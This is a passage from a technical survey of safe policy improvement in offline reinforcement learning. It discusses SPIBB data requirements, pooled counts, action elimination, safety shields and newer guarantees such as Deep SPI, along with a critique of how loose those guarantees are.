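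$$N_\wedge = \frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta_0^2\,(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{8|S|^2|A|^2}{\delta}.$$

The analyst never has to build the new MDP. It appears only in the proof, and SPIBB itself runs unchanged.

In the example with 25 states, the requirement falls from 33 million to 18 million observations per pair. A second bound from Wienhöft and colleagues replaces the general inequality with the exact posterior distribution of a yes-or-no probability under a uniform prior. This lowers the requirement to about 13 million, but the interval behind it is then Bayesian.

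The savings grow with the number of states. In the paper's example with 100 states and $\delta = 0.1$, the three formulas give about 100 million, 21 million and 16 million. The paper describes the reduction at around a hundred states as a factor of 10, but the first new formula reaches that only at about 250 states. For a problem with 118,000 states and 4 actions, at $\delta = 0.05$, the original formula gives 105 billion and the first new one gives 40 million. The new formula is worse than the original only when there are few states and many actions.

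Wienhöft and colleagues say that these numbers are still infeasible in practice. Reducing the logarithmic factor can't change that, because the other factor alone is 1.28 million.

Their experiments therefore start with an ordinary small threshold for SPIBB, compute the loss it allows, and run SPIBB again with the lower threshold that allows the same loss under the new bounds. In the grid, a threshold of 20 would become about 11. Over 1,000 runs per setting, SPIBB with the lowest threshold began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data, and the other two problems gave similar results. This shows that a lower threshold is useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence for the new guarantee, because an allowed loss of 128 is uninformative whether the threshold is 11 or 20.

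### Using what is already known about the environment

The analyst often knows something about the transition probabilities before seeing any data. For example, in a grid with a slippery floor, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. Engelen and colleagues let the analyst specify which state-action pairs share the same probabilities, then pool the observations from those pairs. SPIBB compares the pooled count with its threshold. If all 100 pairs in the grid share one slip probability, reaching 33 million pooled observations requires only 330,000 per pair.

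They also remove actions that can't be part of any optimal policy. For each state, they compute the return that the best policy would get if every transition turned out as badly as possible. If a particular action would return less than this even when everything afterwards went as well as possible, SPIBB can drop it. This test requires knowing the rewards and which transitions can happen, but no observations. A more exact version uses a general-purpose logic solver and is impractical for now. For a single state-action pair in the 25-square grid, one solver took six hours to show that the pair couldn't be removed, and another had not finished after twelve.

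In tests with 1,024 runs per setting, pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 in the grid and in a rock-paper-scissors game. Removing actions reduced it by a factor of up to 100 in the two problems where it had any effect.

As with hierarchical priors, an error in a shared estimate affects every pair that uses it. In three of the five problems, the worst runs fell below the baseline, and further below it with pooling than without. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this in rock-paper-scissors, the only problem where Engelen and colleagues tried it.

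They point out that all the losses stayed within what the theorem allows, but the allowed losses were so large that this offers little reassurance. In rock-paper-scissors, the allowed loss was about 41 points at a threshold of 200 and 19 at 1,000. The game lasts 20 rounds, and the opponent's bias is worth about a tenth of a point per round to a player who fully exploits it. The best policy therefore averages around 2 points and the worst around −2, so no policy could lose 19 points relative to another. In a taxi problem, the allowed loss was 2,895.

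### Ruling out dangerous actions first

Galesloot and colleagues start from a different worry, which is that the baseline SPIBB copies may itself be dangerous. They add a shield, which is a rule that forbids some actions in each state. The user names the unsafe states and the target states, and must also know which transitions are possible. The method then has four steps:

1. Use the log to give each transition probability an interval, wide enough that all the intervals together contain the true values with probability at least $1-\delta$.
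2. For each action, compute the worst-case probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, assuming the safest choices afterwards.
3. Forbid the action if this probability is $1-\theta$ or less, where the user chooses $\theta$.
4. Remove the forbidden actions from the baseline and run SPIBB on what remains.

The intervals need far less data than SPIBB's theorem requires. Hoeffding's inequality gives each interval a half-width of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_T)/(2N)}$, where $N$ is the number of observations of the state-action pair and $\delta_T$ is $\delta$ divided by the number of transitions. The frozen-lake problem has 64 squares, 4 actions and up to three outcomes per action, so at $\delta = 0.1$, about 1,900 observations per pair narrow the intervals to ±0.05.

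They ran each method 1,000 times on four problems. With small logs, the shielded versions generally did better on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average of the unshielded ones. Part of this advantage comes from information about unsafe states and possible transitions that plain SPIBB doesn't have.

The shield guarantees only that a sufficiently safe continuation still exists after an allowed action. The guarantee doesn't account for risks the policy has already taken. Suppose each action carries a 10% risk of an accident, and the agent could avoid all further risk by changing course. With $\theta = 0.2$, the shield allows every one of these actions, but a policy that takes ten of them in a row has an accident 65% of the time.

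The proof also requires every state to have at least one action that passes. With three observations of an action in frozen lake, the intervals cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so most states probably have no such action. In those states, the method allows the action that comes closest to passing and others of similar risk, but the theorem does not cover these actions. The largest benefits in the experiments came with small logs, where the formal guarantee is least likely to apply. SPIBB's own guarantee also changes, because it now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline rather than the policy in use.

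### When states cannot be counted

All these methods count how often each state-action pair occurs. The web shop that describes each visitor with 31 numbers would have over two billion states even if each number were only 0 or 1. The improved formula of Wienhöft and colleagues would require about 63 million observations per pair, not much more than before. But most pairs would occur once or never, so SPIBB would copy the baseline almost everywhere. Pseudo-counts avoid this problem but don't provide a guarantee.

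*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2020) gave an early guarantee for methods that estimate values with a fitted function. Its method estimates how densely the log covers each state-action pair and ignores actions in thinly covered regions when computing the value of a next state. In certain settings, the resulting policy is approximately as good as the best policy that stays within the covered region. Earlier theory required the log to cover the states and actions that any candidate policy might reach, which logs from a cautious baseline rarely do. The new guarantee still depends on whether the chosen class of functions can represent the values well, which can't be established from the log alone.

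*Deep SPI* (2025) moves further from the original problem by considering an agent that keeps collecting data while it learns a compressed description of the states and a model that predicts transitions and rewards. According to the paper, existing guarantees mostly concern fixed logs and MDPs with a table of states. In such a table, the analyst can limit the model's error at every state-action pair, but a neural network that reads images will meet states that no log contains. The paper proves that performance improves from one policy to the next if each update stays within a defined neighbourhood of the current policy, with error terms that depend on how well the model predicts. Prediction errors can be measured during training, and the guarantee uses them where SPIBB uses counts.

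On a standard set of 57 Atari games, the resulting algorithm matched or exceeded strong existing methods, including PPO, a widely used algorithm that also limits the size of each update. Game scores measure how well the agent learns, but not how often an update made the policy worse, which a clinic would need to know. The agent can also recover from a bad update by playing more games, whereas an analyst with a fixed log has to get the decision right before anyone uses the new policy.
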